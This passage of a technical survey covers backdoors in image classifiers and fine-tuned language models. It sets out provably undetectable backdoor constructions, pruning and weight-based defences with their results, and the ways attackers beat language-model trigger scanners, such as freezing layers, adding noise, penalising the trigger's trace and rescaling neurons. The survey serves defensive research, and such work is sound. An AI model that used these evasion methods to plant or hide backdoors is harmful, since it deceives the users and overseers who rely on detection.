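Grond and the handcrafted attacks evade particular defences, but a better defence might still detect them. Some cryptographers and machine-learning researchers have tried to build backdoored models that no practical test of the weights can distinguish from clean ones. Goldwasser and colleagues gave the first such construction in 2022, for networks with a single hidden layer of random weights.

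The backdoor is hidden in how the network's random weights are distributed. In the clean network, each neuron's weights are purely random. In the backdoored network, they are also random but vary slightly more along one secret direction, which involves only a few of the inputs. A trigger that pushes the input in this direction changes the activations enough to alter the answer. Telling the two networks apart means solving a problem called sparse PCA detection, which computer scientists believe is infeasible for large networks when the extra variation is weak enough. Nobody has proved this, but it would follow from a long-standing conjecture about finding hidden clusters in random graphs.

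Trained networks do not have purely random weights. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, get around this by adding randomness. They leave the convolutional layers alone and change the fully connected layers at the end. For each neuron they select, the new weights are

original weights + random noise + ξ × s,

where s is the secret direction and ξ is a random number that differs between neurons. The clean model for comparison has the same noise without the last term.

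A norm is useless for detecting the backdoor here because the weights are about as large as noise alone would make them. In a neuron with 512 inputs and noise of standard deviation 1 on each weight, the norm of the noise is about 22.6 and varies by around 3% from neuron to neuron. If ξ has a variance of 5, the secret term raises the typical norm by about 0.5%, well within the normal variation.

The theorem of Choudhary and colleagues covers every efficient test, not just norms, even if the tester has all the weights and knows the attack method. It rests on these conditions:

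- Sparse PCA detection is as hard as researchers believe.
- The original classifier is confident enough on nearly all images that the added noise does not change its answers.
- The secret term is weak enough compared with the noise.
- The network has a fixed number of fully connected layers, and their width can grow. A tester's advantage over guessing shrinks towards zero as they widen, but the theorem gives no figure for a network of a particular size.

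Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the comparison is artificial, because the clean model in the proof is a noisy copy that ordinary training would not produce. Choudhary and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that a noisy copy that gives the same answers as a clean model is itself clean, so a sound detector must not reject it. That is right if a detector has to judge only whether a backdoor exists, but a cautious user could refuse any model with unexplained noise in its weights. The theorem does not rule out this stricter test, which would raise few false alarms if honest suppliers rarely add such noise.

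The experiments also show a gap between the theorem and networks of ordinary size. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 backdoor had an average ASR of 93.5%, but clean accuracy was 78.3%, compared with 86.8% for the noisy clean copy. A defender who knew what accuracy to expect could notice that difference with 500 clean images. The vision transformer came much closer to the ideal, with an ASR of 99.6%, and lost only 0.2 points of clean accuracy. Choudhary and colleagues tested three detectors that try to reconstruct the trigger, but none based on weight statistics. The rates at which the three detectors flagged backdoored and clean models differed by just 0.12 on average, where 0 is no better than guessing.

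Eggen and colleagues avoid the artificial noise by changing the trained weights. They pick a direction in the network's internal features that already separates two classes and strengthen the response along it. The finished ResNet-18 or vision transformer differs from the clean model only in its output layer. They conjecture, but do not prove, that detection is infeasible, because the tester would have to distinguish two distributions of trained weights without knowing either.

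*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) gives the strongest guarantee, but under the narrowest conditions. It proves that even a tester with unlimited computing power has little chance of telling its backdoored models from clean ones. The proof requires a first layer of fixed random weights that compresses n inputs into a much smaller number m. Ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, the tester's advantage is at most about √(m/n), or 0.1 for hundredfold compression. The later layers must also neither stretch nor shrink differences between their inputs too much. An ordinary ResNet meets neither condition, because it learns its first layer and its ReLUs erase differences between negative values.

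This backdoor gives the attacker a secret change that can be added to any input while leaving the model's output almost the same. The attacker cannot use it to choose a label, but could disguise an input that the model ought to treat differently. Clean models also have pairs of different inputs that produce almost the same output. The attacker's advantage is knowing how to produce these pairs. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that this is infeasible for anyone else under standard cryptographic assumptions.

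| Construction | Networks covered | Weights that differ from the clean model | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | One hidden layer of random weights | Hidden layer | No efficient test, if sparse PCA detection is hard |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained classifiers ending in fully connected ReLU layers | Fully connected layers | The same, compared with a noisy clean copy |
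| Eggen and colleagues | ResNet-18 and vision transformers | Output layer | Conjecture only |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Fixed random first layer, restricted later layers | First layer | Little advantage even with unlimited computing power |

Comparing a norm with a cut-off is an efficient test, so the proofs apply to it. Where their conditions hold, any cut-off that catches the backdoored models must reject clean reference models almost as often. Adding spectral norms, layer statistics or a trained detector would not help. The proofs do not apply to LIRA or DFST, whose designers did not try to meet such conditions. They also do not cover small convolutional filters, since none of these constructions works by shrinking filters.

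An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 1% of the training data for 20 passes. On traffic signs, the average ASR of the ResNet-18 fell from 60.8% to 21.9%. On CIFAR-10, the ASR stayed at 99% or above for both the vision transformer and a small convolutional network.

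## Defences that look for small backdoor filters

Without the trigger, a defender cannot measure the backdoor loss change (BLC), and a small backdoor filter looks like a redundant one. Several defences therefore alter the model first, in a way that should make the two kinds of filter behave differently on clean images.

### ANP: disturbing every neuron a little

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), by Wu and Wang, multiplies each neuron's weights w by 1 + δ and its bias b by 1 + ξ, where δ and ξ can each range from −ε to ε. It searches for the values of δ and ξ across all neurons that most harm the network's performance on clean images. Batch normalisation would cancel these changes, so in networks that use it, ANP perturbs the normalisation's scale γ and shift β instead.

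Wu and Wang tried this on a clean ResNet-18, one with the BadNets backdoor and one with the Input-aware backdoor. The backdoored models made more errors than the clean model under the same limit. They also assigned most of the misclassified images to the attacker's target class, although none of the images carried a trigger.

A channel that outputs zero on clean images may be close to firing, which would explain this result. Suppose the scaled signal on one image is 0.5 and the shift is −0.6, so the ReLU receives −0.1 and outputs zero. With ε = 0.4, ANP can raise the signal to 0.7 and change the shift to −0.36, so the ReLU receives 0.34 and the channel fires. Because these changes are proportional, they have the same effect if the channel is scaled down tenfold and its outgoing weights are scaled up tenfold. Rescaling alone therefore does not hide a backdoor from ANP.

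ANP then learns a mask between 0 and 1 for each neuron by minimising

0.2 × clean loss + 0.8 × clean loss under the worst perturbation.

After 2,000 steps, it prunes the neurons whose masks are below 0.2. With 500 clean images, this cut the attack success rate (ASR) of the Input-aware attack from 98.49% to 0.88%. The main tests did not include LIRA or DFST.

### RNP: forgetting the clean task

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, introduced RNP, which changes the model much more drastically:

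1. Train all the weights to raise the loss on clean images, until accuracy falls to the level of guessing.
2. Freeze the weights, give every filter a mask between 0 and 1, and train the masks to lower the clean loss again.
3. Return to the original model and prune the filters with the lowest masks.

After the first step, the model tends to give the attacker's target label to all clean images. A filter that pushes images towards that label then raises the clean loss, so training lowers its mask. Li, Lyu and colleagues instead suggest that the masks are low because recovery reuses backdoor neurons to make up for the lost clean features, but reuse alone would tend to keep a filter's mask high.

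The second step adjusts whole filters because retraining individual weights could reverse the first step. Li, Lyu and colleagues compared the possible combinations of weight-level and filter-level steps on a BadNets model, and only weight-level unlearning followed by filter-level recovery effectively removed the backdoor. Learning the masks without unlearning first did not reduce the ASR.

RNP pruned 41 filters from the BadNets model, 83 from the DFST model and 112 from the LIRA model. ANP pruned 94, 165 and 158 from the same models. The higher counts for DFST and LIRA may mean that their backdoors occupy more filters, but a defence that locates the backdoor less accurately would also have to prune more.

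Li, Lyu and colleagues also built an attack that trains a backdoored network to match the neuron activations of a clean one. The attack's success rate was 13.22% after RNP, compared with 24.81% after ANP.

However, unlearning is hard to control. When the researchers increased the clean data from 500 to 5,000 images, clean accuracy after RNP fell from nearly 90% to below 30% in the worst cases. The drop was especially large for the Input-aware attack and a clean-label attack. They suspect that RNP fails to distinguish complex triggers from clean features and so prunes filters the model needs.

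### Whether unlearning reaches weaker filters

Li, Jiang and Yi argue that ANP exposes only the strongest backdoor filters, because disturbing a few of them is enough to raise the loss. They say unlearning shrinks most of the clean weights, so even weak backdoor filters become larger relative to the rest. They don't publish filter norms from before and after unlearning, which would test this claim directly.

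ANP's algorithm doesn't quite fit their description. At each step, it starts from a random disturbance and moves every neuron by ε in the direction that raises the loss. It uses only the sign of the gradient, so a weak neuron moves as far as a strong one. With ε = 0.4, the change averages 30%. Weak filters are more likely to escape when ANP learns the masks, because that step depends on the size of the gradient. A filter that supplies a hundredth of the backdoor's effect would get roughly a hundredth of the gradient. RNP has the same weakness in its recovery step, so unlearning has no obvious advantage against a backdoor spread over many small filters.

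### The full procedure of MNP

Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning (MNP) combines unlearning with the weight penalty on large filters. Li, Jiang and Yi describe three kinds of training, followed by pruning:

1. **Clean suppression.** Train all the weights to maximise clean loss − μ × (sum of squared weights), with μ = 0.001, for 20 passes over the clean images.
2. **Weight penalty.** Learn masks between 0 and 1 on the suppressed model, keeping the clean loss low while penalising large filters.
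3. **Clean preserving.** Learn separate masks between 1 and 2 on the original model by minimising clean loss − λ × Σ mₖ‖wₖ‖, with λ = 0.0005.
4. **Pruning.** Add each filter's two masks and prune the 30 filters with the lowest sums from the original model.

Clean preserving strengthens filters as far as the clean loss allows. According to Li, Jiang and Yi, it raises the masks of important clean and hybrid filters and leaves those of backdoor and redundant filters almost unchanged. It can therefore prevent a hybrid filter from being pruned even when the weight penalty gives that filter a low mask. Keeping the filter protects clean accuracy but also preserves any part of the backdoor in it.

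### One backdoor filter and one redundant filter

In the earlier invented example, backdoor filter C and redundant filter D both have a norm of 0.3 and a clean loss change (CLC) of 0.0002. Suppression reduces D's norm by only 0.16%, to about 0.2995, because the penalty on squared weights removes 0.002% of each weight per step, and 20 passes over 500 images in batches of 128 take 80 steps. If C is inactive on clean images, its norm falls by the same amount.

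Suppression could separate the two filters by changing C's effect without changing its size. In the original model, strong clean features outweigh any small push from C towards the target class. Suppression weakens those features, so C's push may determine the prediction. Suppose that removing C would now lower the clean loss from 3.0 to 2.9, while removing D would not change it. Training would then lower C's mask and leave D's near 1.

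The weight penalty has little effect on the masks of small filters. MNP trains its masks with a learning rate of 0.1, so for a filter of norm 0.3 the penalty lowers the mask by 0.1 × 0.0005 × 0.3 = 0.000015 per plain gradient step, or 0.015 over a thousand steps. The change in clean loss lowers C's mask by about 0.01 per step, which is several hundred times faster. MNP therefore works much like RNP for small filters.

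With invented masks for the four filters in the example, the final sums might be:

| Filter | Mask from weight penalty | Mask from clean preserving | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (clean) | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| B (hybrid) | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| C (backdoor) | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| D (redundant) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

A cut-off of 1.5 would remove only C, but this works only if C responds to some clean images after suppression. If C still responds only to the trigger, its mask doesn't affect the clean loss, and MNP can't distinguish C from D.

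Li, Jiang and Yi do not demonstrate this separation. They do not report masks or loss changes for individual filters during the procedure, and they give no figures for their finding that the weight penalty alone was not enough against LIRA and DFST.

### Results on LIRA and DFST

Li, Lyu and colleagues tested ANP and RNP on LIRA and DFST in 2023, and Li, Jiang and Yi repeated the comparison with MNP in 2024. Both groups used ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 and 500 clean images. The remaining ASRs were:

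| Defence | LIRA, 2023 | LIRA, 2024 | DFST, 2023 | DFST, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97.78% | 100% | 100% |
| ANP | 20.25% | 21.25% | 10.80% | 19.80% |
| RNP | 13.51% | 18.62% | 4.61% | 25.67% |
| MNP | – | 9.72% | – | 20.40% |

MNP did better on LIRA than any other defence in the 2024 comparison and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.9 points. On DFST it was no better than ANP at removing the backdoor, although its suppression step was meant to help with both attacks. It lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, compared with 4.3 for ANP. In the 2023 tests, RNP reduced DFST's attack success rate to 4.61%, less than a quarter of the rate MNP left a year later, so differences between the DFST models may matter more than the choice of defence.

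The LIRA result also suggests that the backdoor was fairly concentrated. In the earlier example of a hundred filters with equal shares, the backdoor would still work after a defender pruned 30 of them. MNP pruned 30 filters from the LIRA model, which has 4,810 neurons, and the ASR fell below 10%. The backdoor evidently depended on some of those 30 far more than it would have under an even split, but the result doesn't show whether their norms were small.

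MNP also struggled with backdoors from few poisoned images. With 250 poisoned images, it reduced the ASR of BadNets from 99.05% to 10.40%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.35% to 85.76%. In a version of the attack that shifts every class to the next one, the ASR fell only from 63.51% to 44.38%.

### Detecting a backdoor from a change in correlation

MNP can also test whether a model has a backdoor. It ranks the filters by norm and by CLC, then calculates Spearman's correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they agree and about 0 if they are unrelated. Li, Jiang and Yi expect suppression to preserve this correlation in a clean model and weaken it in a backdoored one. They flag a model if the correlation after suppression is at most 0.2 times its original value. For example, if the correlation was originally 0.6, they flag the model if it falls to 0.12 or below.

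The detector identified 98% of backdoored models on average across six attacks other than LIRA and DFST, with its lowest rate, 92.5%, on Input-aware.

A few small backdoor filters could not cause such a large drop by themselves. Even if suppression moved 30 of 4,810 filters from one end of the CLC ranking to the other, the correlation would change by less than 0.06. The detector must therefore be detecting a much wider change in the network, unless the original correlation was close to zero.

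### How much unlearning changes each neuron

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, score each neuron by how far its weights move during unlearning:

neuron weight change = Σ |weight after unlearning − weight before|.

For BadNets, Input-aware, SSBA and WaNet, neurons' scores from unlearning clean images were strongly correlated with their scores from unlearning triggered images. The neurons that change most when the model unlearns the clean task therefore tend to be the ones that carry the backdoor.

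Lin and colleagues found that unlearning clean images mostly raised neurons' activations on triggered images and changed their activations on clean images little. This conflicts with the explanation behind RNP and MNP, that unlearning mainly weakens clean neurons and leaves backdoor neurons unchanged. If this finding is right, RNP could still work, because a backdoor filter that grows stronger would push more clean images towards the target class.

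Ranking filters by weight change should help find filters that an attacker has shrunk by rescaling, but not filters that are small because training spread the backdoor over many of them. If an attacker shrinks a filter tenfold and compensates elsewhere, its gradients become ten times larger, so a plain gradient step moves its weights further and raises its score. But if training spreads a backdoor over a hundred balanced filters, each filter's outgoing weights are about a tenth as large as those of a single strong filter. The gradients on its incoming weights are then about ten times smaller, which lowers its score.

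The defence built on this score takes the top 15% of neurons and zeroes the 70% of their weights that changed most. It then fine-tunes the model with a penalty on large gradients. With 2,500 clean images on CIFAR-10, it cut the average ASR of eight attacks from 97.29% to 2.18%. The ASR fell to 1.94% for Input-aware and 0.88% for WaNet. The main tests did not cover LIRA or DFST.

Removing only part of a filter preserved more clean accuracy than removing all of it. On four attacks, Lin and colleagues zeroed weights until the ASR was almost zero, without fine-tuning. Clean accuracy was then 81% to 83%, compared with 70% to 76% when they zeroed whole neurons. One would expect this difference if many of the neurons were hybrids.

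### Searching for a stand-in trigger

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, try to create a substitute for the missing trigger. Their method learns a normal mask and an inverse mask together:

| Filter's role | Normal mask | Inverse mask |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly clean | Keep | Prune |
| Mainly backdoor | Prune | Keep |
| Shared | Keep | Keep |

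For each clean image, the method searches for a pixel change that alters the full model's prediction and produces the same new prediction under the inverse mask. The inverse mask removes the mainly clean filters, so the change must act through the others. The method then adjusts the masks so that the model under the normal mask returns to the original prediction.

If this succeeds, the altered images excite backdoor filter C, and pruning C restores the correct answers, while pruning redundant filter D does not. The defender in effect estimates BLC using an invented trigger, and the estimate does not depend on filter norms. Because the method trains all the masks together, it could also find a group of filters that look harmless individually.

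The defence's weakness is that the pixel change may be unrelated to the real backdoor, since small changes can mislead clean models too. Dunnett and colleagues found that the defence worked better when the model classified more of the altered images as the attacker's true target class.

The tests covered 288 combinations of eight attacks, four networks, three datasets and three poisoning rates. The attacks included Input-aware and WaNet, but the main tests left out LIRA and DFST. With two clean images per class, the method left a median ASR of 5.6%, compared with 51.4% for ANP and 71.1% for RNP, but it reduced clean accuracy by a median of 17.3%. With a hundred images per class, that loss fell to 6.5%. On a vision transformer with the Input-aware backdoor, the method left a median ASR of at least 67%.

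### Mixing the model with a reordered copy

A defender may not need to identify the backdoor filters. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that the order of channels in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two filters, along with the matching inputs of the next layer, doesn't change the network's output. Unlike rescaling, it also preserves every filter's norm.

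The defender makes a copy of the model and reorders its channels so that each position holds as different a feature as possible from the original. The next step is to train a curve of models between the original θA and the copy θB:

(1 − t)²θA + 2t(1 − t)θM + t²θB.

Training on clean images adjusts only the middle model θM. At t = 0.4, the weights are 36% original, 48% middle model and 16% copy, so a backdoor filter of any size is mixed with an unrelated one. Clean images can guide training to repair the clean task, but not the backdoor.

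This mixing also harms clean accuracy. In a second stage, the defender reorders the mixed model to match the original again and trains another curve between the two. Peng and colleagues usually repeat the whole process three times. They prove that reordering raises an upper bound on the loss along the curve. A higher bound allows the loss on triggered images to rise but doesn't guarantee it, so the main evidence for the method is its experimental results.

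The tests on ordinary classifiers covered eleven attacks, including Input-aware and WaNet but not LIRA or DFST. The method brought the ASR of every attack tested below 15%. For Narcissus on CIFAR-10, at a poisoning rate of 1%, the ASR fell from 82.87% to 7.88% and clean accuracy fell by three points. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy typically fell from about 84% to between 76% and 80%.

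### Looking for traces in the last layer

A backdoor that uses small convolutional filters may still leave a trace in later layers. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examines only the final layer, which computes each class's score from a weight vector and a bias. Training a model to assign triggered images to the target class often changes that class's weights or bias in an unusual way.

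Their scanner, DFBScanner, calculates up to 62 statistics on these numbers and compares the result with the average for clean models. It takes about a millisecond and needs no images, though Yu and colleagues normally tune it on a collection of clean and backdoored models. In most networks, the best individual indicators were the l2 norm of a class's weights and a closely related measure. Weight size can therefore reveal a backdoor in the last layer even if it does not reveal one in the convolutions.

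Yu and colleagues trained 600 backdoored CIFAR-10 models, one for each combination of six networks, ten attacks and ten target classes. The scanner detected 90.16% of them and wrongly flagged 7.14% of clean models. The attacks included LIRA, Input-aware and WaNet but not DFST. Yu and colleagues do not list detection rates by attack, but the scanner detected all 100 backdoored ResNet-18 models, ten of which must have used LIRA. LIRA was therefore detectable in the last layer of ResNet-18, whatever the size of its filters.

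An attacker who expects this test can train a clean model first, freeze its last layer and then add the backdoor. This method reduced detection to 11.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on traffic signs. On CIFAR-10, it also lowered the model's clean accuracy by 2.7 points and the attack success rate by 9.4 points.

### What happened with Grond

At a poisoning rate of 5%, Grond, the attack that limits outlying channels during training, still had an ASR of 94.01% after ANP and 85.22% after RNP. This may be because its trigger resembles features of the target class. RNP needs the clean task to weaken while the backdoor stays strong. If the two share features, forgetting the clean task also weakens the backdoor, which leaves little difference between them for the recovery step to use.

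Xu, Koffas and colleagues pruned Grond's channels by trigger-activated change (TAC) and lost clean accuracy, even though they used the real trigger to measure it. A better estimate of TAC from clean images would therefore not be enough for a defence that removes whole filters.

Xu, Koffas and colleagues report that Grond also resisted five methods for detecting backdoored models. All five try to reconstruct the trigger. Some work from pixels, as Neural Cleanse does, and others from internal features. Two methods that look for triggered inputs also failed, as did one in which the defender controls training on the poisoned data.

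Defences that change parts of filters or mix them should have a better chance against shared filters. Lin and colleagues use this approach, as do Peng and colleagues, but neither group's main tests include Grond. The closest comparison is Narcissus, which also poisons only images of the target class. Peng and colleagues' method largely removed the Narcissus backdoor, but Narcissus, unlike Grond, does not limit the model's weights.

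## Weight size as a sign of backdoors in language models

Suppliers of language models often fine-tune a published base model, which means training it further on new data. A defender who also has the base model can subtract its weights from the suspect model's and examine only what fine-tuning changed. The defender then measures the size of this change instead of the filter norm.

### The change from the base model

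A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the usual design, each layer has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. Both consist mainly of large weight matrices. The nearest counterpart of a convolutional filter is a single MLP neuron with its incoming and outgoing weights.

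For each matrix, the defender computes

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(base)

and takes its Frobenius norm, which is the l2 norm applied to a whole matrix. Repeating this layer by layer shows where fine-tuning changed the model most.

Fine-tuning changes the weights so little that, without the base model, their size gives practically no sign of it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reports that the change from a clean fine-tune is 0.06% to 0.11% of the norm of the base weights. If a matrix has a norm of 100 and fine-tuning adds a change with a norm of 0.1, the new norm must lie between 99.9 and 100.1, and it is 100.00005 if the change is perpendicular to the original weights.

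Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a partial exception. It leaves the base weights alone and stores the change separately, as the product of two thin matrices, B and A. Anyone who receives such an adapter can compute the size of the change directly.

### How much the size alone reveals

Weight size can be a very good sign of backdoors in adapters. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that simple norm statistics of the product BA perfectly separated backdoored from clean adapters in one group of models. But Khilar cites a weight-based adapter detector whose AUC, the chance of ranking a random backdoored model above a random clean one, fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) relies more on the shape of the weight change than on its size, using measures such as how much of the change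 lies along a few directions, and trains a separate detector for each of three model families.

Clean fine-tuning changes the weights too, so a large change is not suspicious in itself. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, fine-tuned a model with 270 million parameters to write code. In some copies, a trigger made the code send its web requests to a different address. A script scored the tokens that the weight change favoured against 22 clean fine-tunes. In one backdoored model, the entry that revealed the backdoor scored 9.9, while the top scores of the clean models ranged from 5.8 to 14.2. The token stood out even though its score did not, because the change favoured "invalid" where web addresses should end in "test".

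Bulut gave the language model GPT-6 Astra a one-page summary of such tokens that didn't include any norms. GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. It flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. These adapters changed only attention weights, so one of the summary's two tables was empty.

### Recovering the trigger from the weights

Khilar tries to recover the trigger itself without running the suspect model. The main tests use SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, which each have about 360 million parameters and are both fine-tuned to answer questions about capital cities. If a question begins with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", the backdoored model agrees with whatever wrong answer the user suggests. The training data also pair decoys such as "Quartz tally:" with correct answers.

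The method measures how strongly the weight change acts on each token k:

σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖ over the matrices that receive the layer's input.

Here x(k) is the vector that the token produces at that layer in the base model, averaged over five neutral sentence openings. Khilar computes ΔW by subtracting a clean fine-tune of the same base model instead of the base model itself. The defender still needs the base model to compute x(k) and to train clean models for comparison.

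Ranking tokens by σ alone doesn't work well, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same directions whatever the data. The rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore computes

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k),

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of σ(k) across pairs of clean fine-tunes.

Suppose σ is 0.03 for one token and 0.001 for another. If clean models average 0.028 for the first token with a standard deviation of 0.004, its z is 0.5. If they average 0.0002 for the second with a standard deviation of 0.0001, its z is 8. The second token is far more suspicious, but a matrix norm would mostly reflect the first because it contributes much more to the size of the change.

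Khilar computes z for the attention and MLP parts of layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and takes each token's highest value. The method discards punctuation and very short fragments, then returns the token with the highest value. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. It returned a piece of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the two models. It also succeeded on all six backdoors in a third model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar leaves these out of the count because that model had learned the task poorly.

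### Disguising the size of the change

An attacker can keep the backdoor out of the early layers by freezing them during training. With layers 0 to 5 frozen, the attack success rate (ASR) was still 100%. Khilar recovered the trigger from 12 of 14 such models, because layers 6 and 8 still revealed it.

Freezing is easy to notice because the change in a frozen layer is exactly zero. The attacker can hide this by retraining the frozen layers on clean data or by adding random noise with the norm of an ordinary fine-tuning change. Adding the noise left the ASR and clean accuracy the same to two decimal places. The table shows how often Khilar recovered the trigger from SmolLM2 with different rules for choosing layers. A dash means there is no figure.

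| Layers the defender examines | Frozen layers retrained on clean data | Noise in layers 0–5 | Learning rate cut to a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earliest that changed at all | 0 of 10 | – | – |
| Those whose change is not much smaller than in clean models | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 2 |
| Always layers 0 to 8 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 2 of 2 |

Noise of the right size defeats the norm rule by making the wrong layers look normal. The rule also fails when the learning rate is low, because every change is then small and it selects no layers. The fixed window avoids both problems because it ignores norms and always includes layers 6 and 8. However, Khilar chose this window knowing where the signal would be once layers 0 to 5 were frozen, so these results are not an independent test of it.

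The fixed window fails if the attacker freezes layers 0 to 12 and fills them with noise or with a change copied from a clean fine-tune. Khilar recovered the trigger from none of 16 such models, eight of each kind. The noise left the attack success rate at 100%, while the copied change destroyed half of the backdoors in its eight models. Scanning layers 0 to 20 didn't help, because layers with no information about the trigger can produce higher values of z by chance.

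An attacker who knows the method can also train against it by adding the sum of ‖ΔW x(trigger)‖² over the scanned layers to the training loss. This penalty resembles Grond's limit on strong channels. In all eight models that Khilar trained this way, the method no longer returned the trigger, while the ASR stayed at 100% and clean accuracy at 88%. The trigger still ranked first in at least one part of one layer in every model. Reporting the top token from each part would therefore have revealed the trigger, but Khilar did not measure how many false alarms that would cause.

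### A trace is not a mechanism

Changes in a model's weights can reveal a backdoor even if the backdoor doesn't need them to work. Khilar tested this by restoring all the scanned weights, which held a trace of the trigger, to their values in the base model. The attack success rate (ASR) was still 97%.

The backdoor seems to have been spread redundantly over many layers, since no block of four layers was necessary for it, and in three models Khilar had to reset the first 7, 9 and 15 layers to remove it. A trace can also remain after the backdoor is gone. In one Qwen model, the trigger still ranked first after retraining had completely destroyed the backdoor.

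Even so, the trace can help a defender stop the backdoor. Deleting the recovered token from the prompt cut the average ASR across six models from 100% to 5% and left clean accuracy at 88%. Editing the early layers to remove their response to that token did slightly worse, with an ASR of 10% and a clean accuracy of 86%.

A phrase can leave a trace in a model's weights without triggering a backdoor. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on five kinds of backdoor. They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For three of the five kinds, their search of the weights ranked the trigger at or near the top in the backdoored model, but also ranked it high in the controls. The controls had also learned to recognise the phrase, although it did not make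 them misbehave.

Khilar's decoys only partly rule out this problem. The word "ledger" occurs in two decoys as well as in the trigger, so the model saw it more often than words that occur in only one decoy. But in an earlier test with the trigger "Zenith protocol:", "protocol" ranked between first and fifth in three backdoored models and 107th in a counterpart without the backdoor, so the backdoor itself probably contributes to the trace.

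The same distinction appears in a model's activations. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters in which a trigger makes English text continue in French or German. They broke the activations down into separate features. Some features in the attention and MLP parts identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but removing them rarely stopped the switch in language. Removing selected features from the residual stream, the vector that runs through all the layers, reduced the rate of French from 82% to 3% in one test on the larger model.

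### Neurons with little effect on ordinary tasks

Zeng and colleagues show that a few neurons they call dormant can carry a backdoor in AI agents, which are language models that perform tasks by issuing commands. A neuron is dormant if switching it off barely changes the model's predictions on ordinary tasks. They state that this differs from having a small weight norm, so dormant neurons, like inactive filters, may have weights of any size.

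The weight norms of such neurons can reveal a backdoor, even without a base model for comparison. In a test on 35 backdoored and 31 clean models, a detector based on the largest outgoing weight norm in the last MLP caught 71% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 16% of the clean ones. Adding four other measurements, two of which also use norms, raised detection to 91% and lowered false alarms to 10%.

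This fits the argument that a backdoor needs large weights when only a few neurons carry it. The backdoored models were all variants of three base models, altered by the same attack, so the detector may do worse on other backdoors.

### What carries over from convolutional filters

Rescaling causes almost the same problem in language models. Petrowitsch and colleagues took a model with a backdoor that makes it mention whales, then reordered its hidden units and rescaled them by powers of two without changing the function it computes. Before the change, their best weight-based method ranked a whale-related word first among 72,558 tokens; afterwards, the highest-ranked whale-related word was 101st. Comparing the two models' outputs still ranked a whale-related word first.

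Reordering the neurons hides the backdoor's trace but makes the weight change much larger. If a matrix has a norm of 100 and reordering makes it roughly perpendicular to the original, the difference has a norm of about √(100² + 100²), or 141, instead of 0.1. A defender would notice at once that something was wrong. They could probably undo the reordering by matching each neuron to the most similar one in the base model, since ordinary fine-tuning changes neurons so little.

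Weight decay is the usual reason for linking a filter's size to its importance, but Khilar's experiments did not use it. The size of a fine-tuning change depends heavily on the learning rate and the length of training. Two of Khilar's models without backdoors triggered false alarms only because they were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each change to the norm typical of clean models before comparing the models removed these false alarms without missing any backdoor in that test.

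A small change to a layer differs from a small filter because the layer still does everything it did in the base model, so pruning it could ruin the model. The equivalent of pruning is to restore the layer to its base weights, which can remove what fine-tuning added while keeping the base model's abilities.

Comparing the weights with those of a base model would also work for image classifiers if the supplier had fine-tuned a known network. A classifier that the attacker trained from scratch has no base model, so a defender looking for small backdoor filters has to judge the finished weights without a comparison.
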